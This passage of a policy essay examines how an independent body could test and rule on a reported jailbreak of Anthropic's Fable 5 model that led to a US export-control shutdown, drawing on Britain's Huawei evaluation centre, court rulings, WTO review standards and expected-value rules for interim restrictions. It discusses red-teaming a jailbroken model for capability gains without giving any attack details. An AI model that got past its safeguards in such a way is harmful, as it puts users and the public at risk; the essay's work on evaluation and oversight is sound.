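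Both models were offline for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). On this timetable, the summary would have come out a week after the directive, 11 days before the models came back online. The provisional score would have been ready on the day talks between Anthropic and the government reportedly reached an impasse.

The directive could have stopped the work on Friday evening, when Anthropic switched the models off. The body would therefore need a legal exemption for its staff and laboratories, agreed before any dispute. The developer would also have to keep the preserved version running for them.

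The weekend comparison is the hardest step to finish on time. The body needs about 330 tasks per system to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point gain. Because Amazon's technique included several manual steps, a person has to work through each task on the jailbroken model. If each task takes half an hour, the work takes 165 hours, or about seven people working eight-hour days for three days. If each takes three hours, about 41 people are needed over the same three days.

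A body with 13 such people could finish only about 100 of the three-hour tasks. If Fable 5 and the best alternative each completed 26 of them, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −12 to +12 percentage points. The reviewers could report that they had found no gain, but they could not rule out a 10-point gain. They should publish the provisional score as a range, perhaps from CJS-0 to the level for a 12-point gain, and continue testing.

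Testing whether the technique could help an attacker carry out a whole attack would take longer. A typical successful run on UK AISI's Zero Energy range took GPT-6 Astra more than half the time available in a three-day test. The body could make several long attempts over the weekend, but a few failures would provide little reassurance.

Two days for replies is short, though both sides would have had Amazon's evidence since the first day. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The body could publish the replies next to its findings, with any changes it made in response. If a government relied on evidence that Anthropic couldn't see, a staff member with security clearance could examine it, and the summary could list the conclusions that depended on it.

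The summary should give the results, the number of attempts and the models compared, but leave out the prompts, especially if the technique still works. Anthropic's new classifier was not in place by 19 June, so the full report would have had to wait until it was.

The suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak would need a separate investigation. The body could start it on the first day but couldn't reliably predict how long it would take. It should therefore issue its summary without waiting for the result, and say in the summary that the question remains open.

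## What would lead governments and developers to trust its findings?

Even a summary within a week would have settled little in June unless both sides had been willing to hand over their evidence and believe the result. Governments fear that testers will leak intelligence or grow too close to the industry and go easy on it. Developers fear that testers will leak trade secrets, that politicians will use findings to punish a company they dislike, and that rivals will bring claims to hurt them.

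The parties need to agree on the testers before a dispute begins, because an expert whom one side picks in the middle of one is easy to dismiss. In the June dispute, Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris for an outside opinion on Amazon's report. The administration then cast her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios, despite her seat on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

### Amazon's conflicting interests

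Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, stood both to lose and to gain money from a restriction on Fable 5. The figures come from Nolan (2026), *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*.

| Amazon's role | Likely effect of taking Fable 5 offline |
|---|---|
| Investor | Loss. Its stake was worth roughly $135 billion to $160 billion at Anthropic's latest valuation. |
| Cloud supplier | Possible loss. Anthropic had promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services in the next decade. |
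| Reseller | Mixed. Amazon's Bedrock service sells Claude, but also competing models. |
| Competitor | Gain. Amazon has its own AI products and has invested in rival firms. |

*Investor and Informant*, in the newsletter aicentral, points out that the export controls affected none of the competing models on Bedrock. Still, even a 1% fall in the value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic would have cost it about $1.4–1.6 billion on paper, and Anthropic had just filed to go public, so Amazon probably had more to lose than to gain. That makes Amazon less likely to have exaggerated the finding to hurt a competitor, but it does not show that the finding was serious. Amazon has not explained its reasons. A spokesperson told Axios only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

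Other likely claimants have similar conflicts. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic and competes with it, while Microsoft and Nvidia have agreed to invest in it. Refusing claims from such companies would exclude many of those best able to find a serious flaw. The body could make claimants declare their interests, and it could also publish how many of each claimant's earlier claims the testers had confirmed. That record would soon embarrass a company that kept bringing weak claims against its rivals.

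The rules should be stricter for the people who judge a claim. They should have no financial interest in any company involved, including those whose models serve as the baseline.

### Britain's Huawei centre

The closest precedent for such a body is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. British phone networks used a lot of telecommunications equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company, and officials worried that it put critical infrastructure at risk. Under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the centre in November 2010 to look for security flaws in its own products. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, while GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, directed the technical work.

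Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. When it learned otherwise, it objected that a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide enough assurance or to be seen to do so, according to the UK Government's response (2013).

In his 2013 review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*, National Security Adviser Kim Darroch accepted that having Huawei employ the centre's staff appeared to create conflicts of interest, but he recommended keeping them as Huawei employees. This gave them complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Outsiders would have had to deal with Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers.

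Darroch instead reduced Huawei's control over the centre. GCHQ would take the lead in appointing senior staff, and an oversight board would check the centre's work and independence. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, came to chair the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Other members came from Huawei, government departments and two phone companies, BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but when members disagreed, GCHQ could decide. The government also paid Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence each year.

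The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018, who needed the same level of security clearance as intelligence officers. They examined Huawei's source code and tested its products separately and together in copies of real phone networks. In 2018 they completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of larger systems. They reported flaws directly to the phone companies and to Huawei's engineers.

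### Why the centre could give only limited assurance

In July 2018 the board wrote in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* that it could give "only limited assurance" about the risks to national security. One reason was that some security-critical software from other suppliers would lose its existing support in 2020, often before the Huawei products containing it reached end of life.

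The other, more basic reason was that although the centre's staff could find flaws in the source code they had, they could not be sure that the same code was running in British networks. Phone equipment runs a binary, a file that a program called a compiler produces from source code. To show that they had examined the right code, the staff needed to compile it themselves and get a file equivalent to the one in the networks. Huawei's process was too disorderly for this. It used outdated tools, some of which could produce different results from the same code, on machines that still held leftovers from earlier work.

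The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* was harsher, describing "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. One example was the software for a mobile base station. An older release contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. A newer release had only six complete copies, but still appeared to contain code with 10 publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, programmers had given unsafe functions the names of safe ones. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improvements. The board described this as an initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified.

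But the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed there were no "backdoors" (hidden ways in) in its technology. That claim went too far, because the NCSC's judgement covered only the defects the centre had found, and nobody could confirm that the centre had the right code.

The centre also examined only Huawei's products, so its reports could not show whether competitors' code was any better. An AI body that tested one developer far more thoroughly than the others would have the same problem, and that developer could fairly complain.

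### Why Britain removed Huawei anyway

These reports did not lead directly to a ban. In January 2020 the British government still allowed high-risk suppliers such as Huawei to provide up to 35% of the less sensitive part of 5G networks. On 15 May the United States tightened its sanctions, cutting Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products with unfamiliar parts or untested tools, and that checking the results might be impossible. On 14 July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year. It also ordered the removal of all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027 (*Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, 2020).

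The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* states that the board had no input into these decisions. Fortune (2020) described the ban as giving in to pressure from the United States and many members of the ruling Conservative Party. Both the technical reason and the political pressure may have mattered. The centre's findings had an indirect effect, because the NCSC cited Huawei's poor engineering as a reason to doubt that it could redesign its products safely.

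The sanctions also stopped the centre from working properly. It belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on a US list of restricted companies, so Huawei could no longer send it the affected equipment and designs. Darroch had kept the staff inside Huawei to protect their access, but seven years later they lost access to these items because they were part of the company. The NCSC began working to move the centre into a separate legal entity. An AI body should be separate from every developer from the start, with its access guaranteed by law or contract.

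The centre's main achievement was to get Huawei and the British government to agree on the facts. Its board, which included Huawei executives, unanimously approved the 2018 and 2019 reports, and neither report had a secret annex. That agreement didn't extend to policy, and it didn't reassure the US government.

### Why ruling against a funder builds trust

The centre's reports were believable partly because they were inconvenient for both sides. They embarrassed the company that paid for the work but did not support the suspicion that China had planted the flaws.

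An invented example shows how much an inconvenient finding can tell outsiders. Suppose an honest tester would rule against its funder in 40% of cases, and a captured one in only 5%. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely should, after one ruling against the funder, put the chance that the tester is honest at

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 89%.

If the tester's first ten rulings all favour the funder, the chance falls to

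0.60¹⁰ / (0.60¹⁰ + 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 1%.

A tester that sides with its funder in ten cases may simply have judged all ten correctly. To look independent, a captured tester could rule against its funder in minor cases, and any tester might become too harsh. Outsiders therefore need to know how important each case was and whether later evidence supported the verdict.

A public record of the body's cases would let governments and developers check how reliable its findings are. It should list every case, including those the claimant withdrew, and give the parties, the funding source, the verdict, the testers' confidence in it, and any later correction. If the testers said they were 90% confident in each of 50 verdicts, about 45 should turn out to be right.

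In 2016, staff at the Huawei centre reported many of the problems with Huawei's build process, and Huawei rejected the findings. The board's 2019 report recorded both the rejection and the later work showing that the problems were real and widespread.

### Are today's testers too close to industry or the White House?

*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that CAISI is not independent of industry. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Hatheway, who studies technology policy at Columbia University, also objects to White House plans for company executives to help design the review of their own models. Even METR, a non-profit she praises, receives free computing credits from developers it works with.

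Darroch gives the best reply, that testers who are close to a company get better access. Hatheway's account partly supports this, since she notes that developers often refuse full access to organisations they have no relationship with. She also accepts that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous. But at the Huawei centre, people outside the company led the senior appointments and published the results, while CAISI has no similar protection from its own department.

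The main evidence that CAISI is too close to the White House comes from reports that officials had ordered it to stop publishing its test findings. Supporters of government testing can reasonably answer that elected officials should control national security policy, but this does not show that CAISI would be free to contradict the Commerce Secretary. Its published comparisons of Chinese models do not show this either, because criticising a foreign competitor's product carries little political risk for an American agency.

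### Safeguards with a track record

Security clearances have worked, but they are slow. The Huawei centre removed four recruits in 2017 and 2018 after they failed vetting. New staff worked under escort until they had clearance, which typically took six months. An AI body would therefore have to hire its testers long before a dispute. It would also need a few cleared people at each developer, so that the company could respond to secret evidence.

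There is also some evidence that secure premises build trust. British security officials and Huawei's headquarters both had to approve the centre's new building before it could hold all of Huawei's source code. Huawei continued to supply code, which suggests it had some confidence in the arrangement. An AI body could run models on isolated machines in a similar building and let the developer check that nothing confidential left.

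Courts have long dealt with evidence that one side cannot see. Under a 1980 American law, the Classified Information Procedures Act, a judge in a criminal case can let prosecutors replace secret evidence with an unclassified summary. The summary must leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence. If the government refuses to release enough information for that, the judge can dismiss the charge.

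In June, officials could have told Anthropic which dates and kinds of account they associated with the suspected China-linked group, without explaining how they knew. Anthropic could then have searched its logs. Even those details might have revealed too much about an intelligence source, in which case the body would have had to leave the accusation unresolved.

The OPCW's use of two laboratories is good evidence that rival governments will accept repeat testing. The Huawei centre relied instead on the NCSC to review its competence, which gave outsiders less protection if the centre and the NCSC made the same error.

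The centre's reports also show how to publish findings without helping attackers. In 2018, phone companies received details of several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems, while the public learned roughly how many there were and what types they were. The board agreed to consider Huawei's requests to keep commercial matters confidential, but only if it could still report the risks properly.

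An AI body could adopt the same rule for both sides. A developer could ask it to leave out trade secrets, and a government could ask it to protect intelligence sources, but neither could remove the verdict or hide that something was missing. The body might also hold back the details of a working jailbreak until the developer had fixed it or a deadline had passed. If it published a hash of the full report on the first day, readers could later use the hash to verify that nobody had changed the text.

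### Safeguards that are only plausible

The case for giving the director a long fixed term rests on indirect evidence, such as the pressure on Boeing's delegated staff. Even with a long term, a director who wants reappointment or a later job in industry may try to please the people who could offer it. The term should therefore not be renewable, and the director should have to wait after leaving before taking a job in industry.

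Hatheway recommends combining government and philanthropic money. This is a sensible precaution, though the evidence that it matters is inconsistent. TÜV Rheinland, paid by a breast-implant manufacturer, missed a fraud, but the Huawei centre criticised Huawei, its sole funder. Control over budgets and appointments may matter more than where the money comes from. Ernst & Young found no sign that Huawei had restricted the centre's spending in 2017, though the centre's poor records made it hard to tell whether it had kept to its budget.

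There is also little evidence about whether conflict-of-interest rules change decisions. The phone companies on the Huawei board had to withdraw from discussions in which they had a commercial interest, but the board's reports do not show what would have happened without that rule.

It is harder to judge whether publishing dissents would increase trust. The Huawei board's unanimity made its reports more persuasive, because Huawei could not easily disown them. But a board that insists on consensus may weaken its conclusions until everyone can sign. If one of five reviewers thought a jailbreak was far more dangerous than the others did, officials would want to know why. The losing side would quote the dissent. The dissenter should therefore have to identify the test or assumption in dispute, so that another laboratory could check it.

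## What should happen while the body is testing and after it reports?

Even a fast test takes days, and officials have to decide whether people can keep using the model in the meantime. In June 2026 they restricted the models immediately, and Anthropic had few ways under US law to challenge that decision in court.

### The export-control order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce can send one privately, without inviting comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that Commerce had regularly sent such letters to semiconductor companies about specific customers in China, but that the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

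Courts usually review agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside arbitrary ones. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from this review. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but those arguments are harder to win than a claim that officials misjudged the evidence. A court might therefore never have reached the main technical question of what Amazon's jailbreak could do.

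An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June. According to Rasser, the company relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise executive decisions of great economic or political importance. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

Lawyers mainly disputed whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter cited two provisions. One covers military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

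Under the deemed-export rule, Commerce had to show that a foreigner who used Fable 5 inside the United States received a "release" of technology. According to the essay, it is doubtful that such use counts as a release. A user sees the model's answers but never its parameters or source code, and Commerce itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can extract some of Fable 5's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But its rules already exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

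In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the government's legal framework at least plausible. He suggests that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, and whether they could was in dispute. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

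### How courts treated the Pentagon's claim

Judges have ruled on another security claim against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that Anthropic sued in two courts because each law has its own route for judicial review.

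A federal judge in California suspended one designation in March and ruled against the Pentagon in late August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the court found the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Axios expected the government to appeal.

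On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a security risk. The majority accepted that the Pentagon does not have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations.

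Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the Pentagon should first have tried something less damaging, such as not buying Claude (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The panel's ruling still stood when he wrote on 20 November.

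The two decisions can both stand because they concern different laws. The appeals ruling suggests that a technical body's report might not be enough to defeat the government in court, since officials can win by showing good support for their view even if others disagree. But the Pentagon was predicting how a supplier might behave, which no laboratory can test. Judges would have less reason to defer to officials about what a jailbroken model can do.

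### Anthropic's draft bill and its rival

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block the model. The main rival bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July with four colleagues. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the act as pending in a House committee.

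| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal court in Washington, for 45 days at first, if Commerce asks | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Danger required | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or death or severe injury to over 50 people | Imminent catastrophic risk, with nearly the same figures |
| Outside evaluators | Certify themselves | Need a government licence |
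| State safety laws | Overrides many, and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk | Overrides many of the same laws, but without that last restriction |

Details of Anthropic's draft bill come from *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). BillTrack50 and PolicyRisk summarise the FRONTIER Act, under which breaking an emergency order could cost a developer up to $10 million.

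Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's version. Under it, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits.

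Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's full response and disagrees, arguing that the government should take the model down first and let the developer challenge the order quickly afterwards because some AI disasters would be irreversible. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws and is open to changing the rules on blocking.

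Cimino also said that the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. This weakens the argument that the draft would keep officials from stopping a dangerous model quickly. But Commerce could still have sent the same letter in June, so the draft would not have protected Anthropic from the kind of order that apparently inspired it.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a clearer legal basis for such an order, though the same person would make the accusation and order the shutdown. Rasser's proposal would reduce this problem. He wants a new agency to carry out a 72-hour emergency review, after which it could issue a temporary order. Officials would then have 30 days to obtain independent validation and publish a written decision. If they missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

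### How trade panels review a country's science

A court reviewing such an order would have to decide how closely to examine the science. World Trade Organization (WTO) panels face the same problem when a country blocks imports on health grounds and the exporter says the danger is invented. Panels can appoint scientific experts to advise them but are not supposed to carry out their own risk assessment.

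In *Japan–Apples*, the United States challenged Japan's restrictions on American apples. Japan feared that the fruit would bring in fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, and required measures such as a 500-metre buffer zone around orchards. A WTO panel consulted four experts and concluded that the risk from mature apples without symptoms was negligible. In November 2003 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the panel's ruling against Japan. It agreed that Japan's assessment was too general, because Japan had not separately evaluated how likely apples were to spread the disease. It also rejected Japan's argument that the panel should have deferred to Japan's more cautious reading of the evidence.

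WTO rules allow a country to impose temporary restrictions when the scientific evidence is insufficient for a proper risk assessment. The country must rely on the relevant information it has, look for more, and review the restrictions within a reasonable time. Japan could not use this exception just because some uncertainty remained about fire blight, which scientists had already studied extensively. In June 2026, by contrast, nobody had independently tested Amazon's technique, so a similar rule could have allowed a short restriction while someone tested it.

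The Appellate Body explained its approach more fully in *Continued Suspension* (2008), which grew out of Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. It said that a panel should not decide whether a country's risk assessment is correct. The panel should check four things:

1. What scientific basis did the country rely on? It can be a minority view.
2. Does that science come from a qualified and respected source, and is it rigorous enough to count as reputable?
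3. Is the reasoning from the evidence objective and coherent?
4. Do the results justify the restriction?

The Appellate Body found that the panel in the hormone case had gone too far by choosing between the experts' opinions itself. It also found that two of the experts should not have advised the panel, because they had helped produce the international assessments that Europe was disputing. An AI body could face the same problem if its testers had approved a model's safeguards before release.

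The government would probably have failed this test in June because Lutnick's letter gave no scientific basis. If officials had based their scientific case on Amazon's report, they could have relied on a respected source, but they would still have had to explain how they concluded from scripts that test software repairs that there was a threat to national security. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models would have been relevant, but a court would not have had to decide which side was right.

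This standard suits temporary restrictions, because officials have to act before the evidence is complete. It is too weak for a permanent withdrawal, because a respectable minority view can turn out to be wrong. Once the body has finished testing, the government should have to show that the claim is probably true. The WTO process is also far too slow to copy directly. *Japan–Apples* took about 18 months from the creation of the panel to the appeal ruling.

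### When to restrict a model during testing

A simple rule can help officials decide what to do before the results arrive. Let C be the daily cost of restricting the model and H the daily harm that the restriction would prevent if the claim is true. Let p be the probability that it is true. Restricting the model costs C either way, while leaving it available costs p × H on average. Officials should therefore restrict it if

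p × H > C, or p > C/H.

In an invented example, restricting the model costs $20 million a day, and leaving it unrestricted does $200 million of harm a day if the claim is true. The threshold for restricting it is then 20/200, or 10%, so officials who think there is a 15% chance that the claim is true should restrict the model. The length of the test does not affect the threshold, because both amounts grow by the same proportion each day.

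The cost of the restriction includes the work that customers cannot do and the flaws that defenders cannot find. Legion told the court that losing access was threatening its viability as a business. Only the damage that the restriction would prevent counts as harm. If attackers could do three-quarters of the damage with other tools, the restriction would prevent only $50 million of harm a day, and the threshold would rise to 40%.

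Officials should update the probability as results come in. Suppose they start at 15%, and an early test finds no capability gain. Such a test might give that result 80% of the time if the claim is false and 20% of the time if it is true. The new probability is

(0.15 × 0.20) / (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80) ≈ 4%.

This is below the 10% threshold, so they should lift the restriction while the remaining tests continue.

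The rule changes if officials have a cheaper option than a full shutdown. Suppose the developer can widen its classifiers, which costs $3 million a day in blocked harmless requests and prevents 80% of the harm.

| Response | Average daily loss if p is 10% | Average daily loss if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model as it is | $20 million | $100 million |
| Widen the classifiers | $7 million | $23 million |
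| Withdraw the model | $20 million | $20 million |

Widening the classifiers is now the best choice for any probability between about 2% and 42.5%, and withdrawal makes sense only above that. Officials who consider only a shutdown or no action will therefore shut down models too often. In June, Anthropic needed up to three weeks to deploy its new classifier, but it might have been able to restrict the model to known customers much sooner.

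### Very large harms and uncertain probabilities

The rule is less reliable for catastrophes, because an official could justify almost any restriction by describing a large enough disaster. Suppose officials fear an attack that would cost $1 trillion, and think that if the claim is true, the attack has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each day the model stays available. The average harm is then $1 billion a day, and the threshold falls to 2%. If they imagine a $100 trillion disaster instead, the threshold falls to 0.02%.

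Mowshowitz would probably accept a very low threshold for a shutdown, because a developer can recover from a mistaken one, while some catastrophes can't be reversed. That is a good reason to act early on a credible claim. But the same reasoning could keep every advanced model offline indefinitely, and shutdowns can cause lasting harm if attackers exploit a flaw that defenders would otherwise have repaired.

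Officials should therefore have to meet two minimum conditions before using the rule. Someone other than the claimant should reproduce the bypass, which may take only hours, and officials should explain in writing how the capability could lead to the harm they fear. If waiting even that long seems too dangerous, they could impose a restriction that expires after 72 hours unless they meet both conditions. The body could also publish standard estimates of harm in advance, so nobody can choose a convenient figure during a dispute.

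The probability may be just as hard to estimate. If three experts put it at 2%, 5% and 30%, their average is about 12%, which is above the 10% threshold, but their median is only 5%. Officials can't apply the rule until they choose how to combine the estimates.

One approach is to compare the worst mistake under each choice. If the true probability is 2%, restricting the model wastes an average of $16 million a day ($20 million minus 2% of $200 million). If it is 30%, leaving the model available costs $40 million a day more than restricting it. This approach favours a restriction because the second loss is larger, but it gives the most extreme expert a lot of influence. The body should publish each estimate with its reasons and first run the test most likely to settle the disagreement.

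### Matching the response to the finding

Rasser proposes responses that become stricter as the danger increases. The table adapts his list and adds findings that reject a claim or leave it unresolved.

| The body's finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Claim rejected | Lift any restriction immediately |
| Bypass works but adds little capability | Patch it and monitor for misuse |
| Moderate capability gain | Limit the riskiest functions to verified users and keep more detailed logs |
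| Serious gain, and attackers can easily get past the safeguards | Limit the model to trusted partners until new safeguards pass a test |
| Serious gain, imminent mass harm and no workable fix | Withdraw the model and warn defenders |
| Unresolved | Use the mildest measure that the interim rule supports, with an expiry date |

Officials could use severity levels to help choose a row, but they should also consider whether a repair is available. A severe jailbreak that a developer can block in an hour may need only a short interruption, while a less severe one with no fix could justify months of limited access.

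A restriction order should also specify what would end it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that Fable 5 returned through private letters, without a published standard for what had satisfied the government. It also warns that companies may disclose fewer vulnerabilities if disclosure can lead to a recall. An order could list the tests a repaired model must pass, and the body could start retesting as soon as the developer submits a fix.

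Congress could give the findings legal weight without letting the body make the final decision. Interim restrictions could end automatically if the body rejected the claim. If the government still wanted to restrict the model, it would have to issue a new order with written reasons, which a court could review within days, on a timetable like those for emergency aviation appeals and device recall hearings. The court should be able to hear secret evidence in private, since the government may know about attacks that the testers do not.

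### Why a finding cannot recall an open-weight model

These responses would not work for an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded it can keep running the old version after the developer releases a safer one.

The law creates another obstacle. According to the Harvard Law Review, US export rules exempt software that is already widely available, which protects free access to information. An American recall order also would not bind the Chinese companies that make many of the strongest open-weight models.

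A government could still ask hosting sites to remove a dangerous model and cloud companies to stop offering it. This would hinder people without expensive hardware, but a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group could easily keep a copy. If removal would prevent only 5% of the $200 million daily harm, it would save at most $10 million a day, so under the interim rule it would not be worth a cost of $20 million even if the claim were certainly true.

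The body's findings would be most useful before the developer publishes the weights, when a delay can still keep attackers from getting them. The body should first retrain the model the way an attacker might, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and test it without safeguards. If someone discovers the danger only after release, the body can help software makers find and repair the flaws the model can exploit, and warn the organisations most likely to be attacked.
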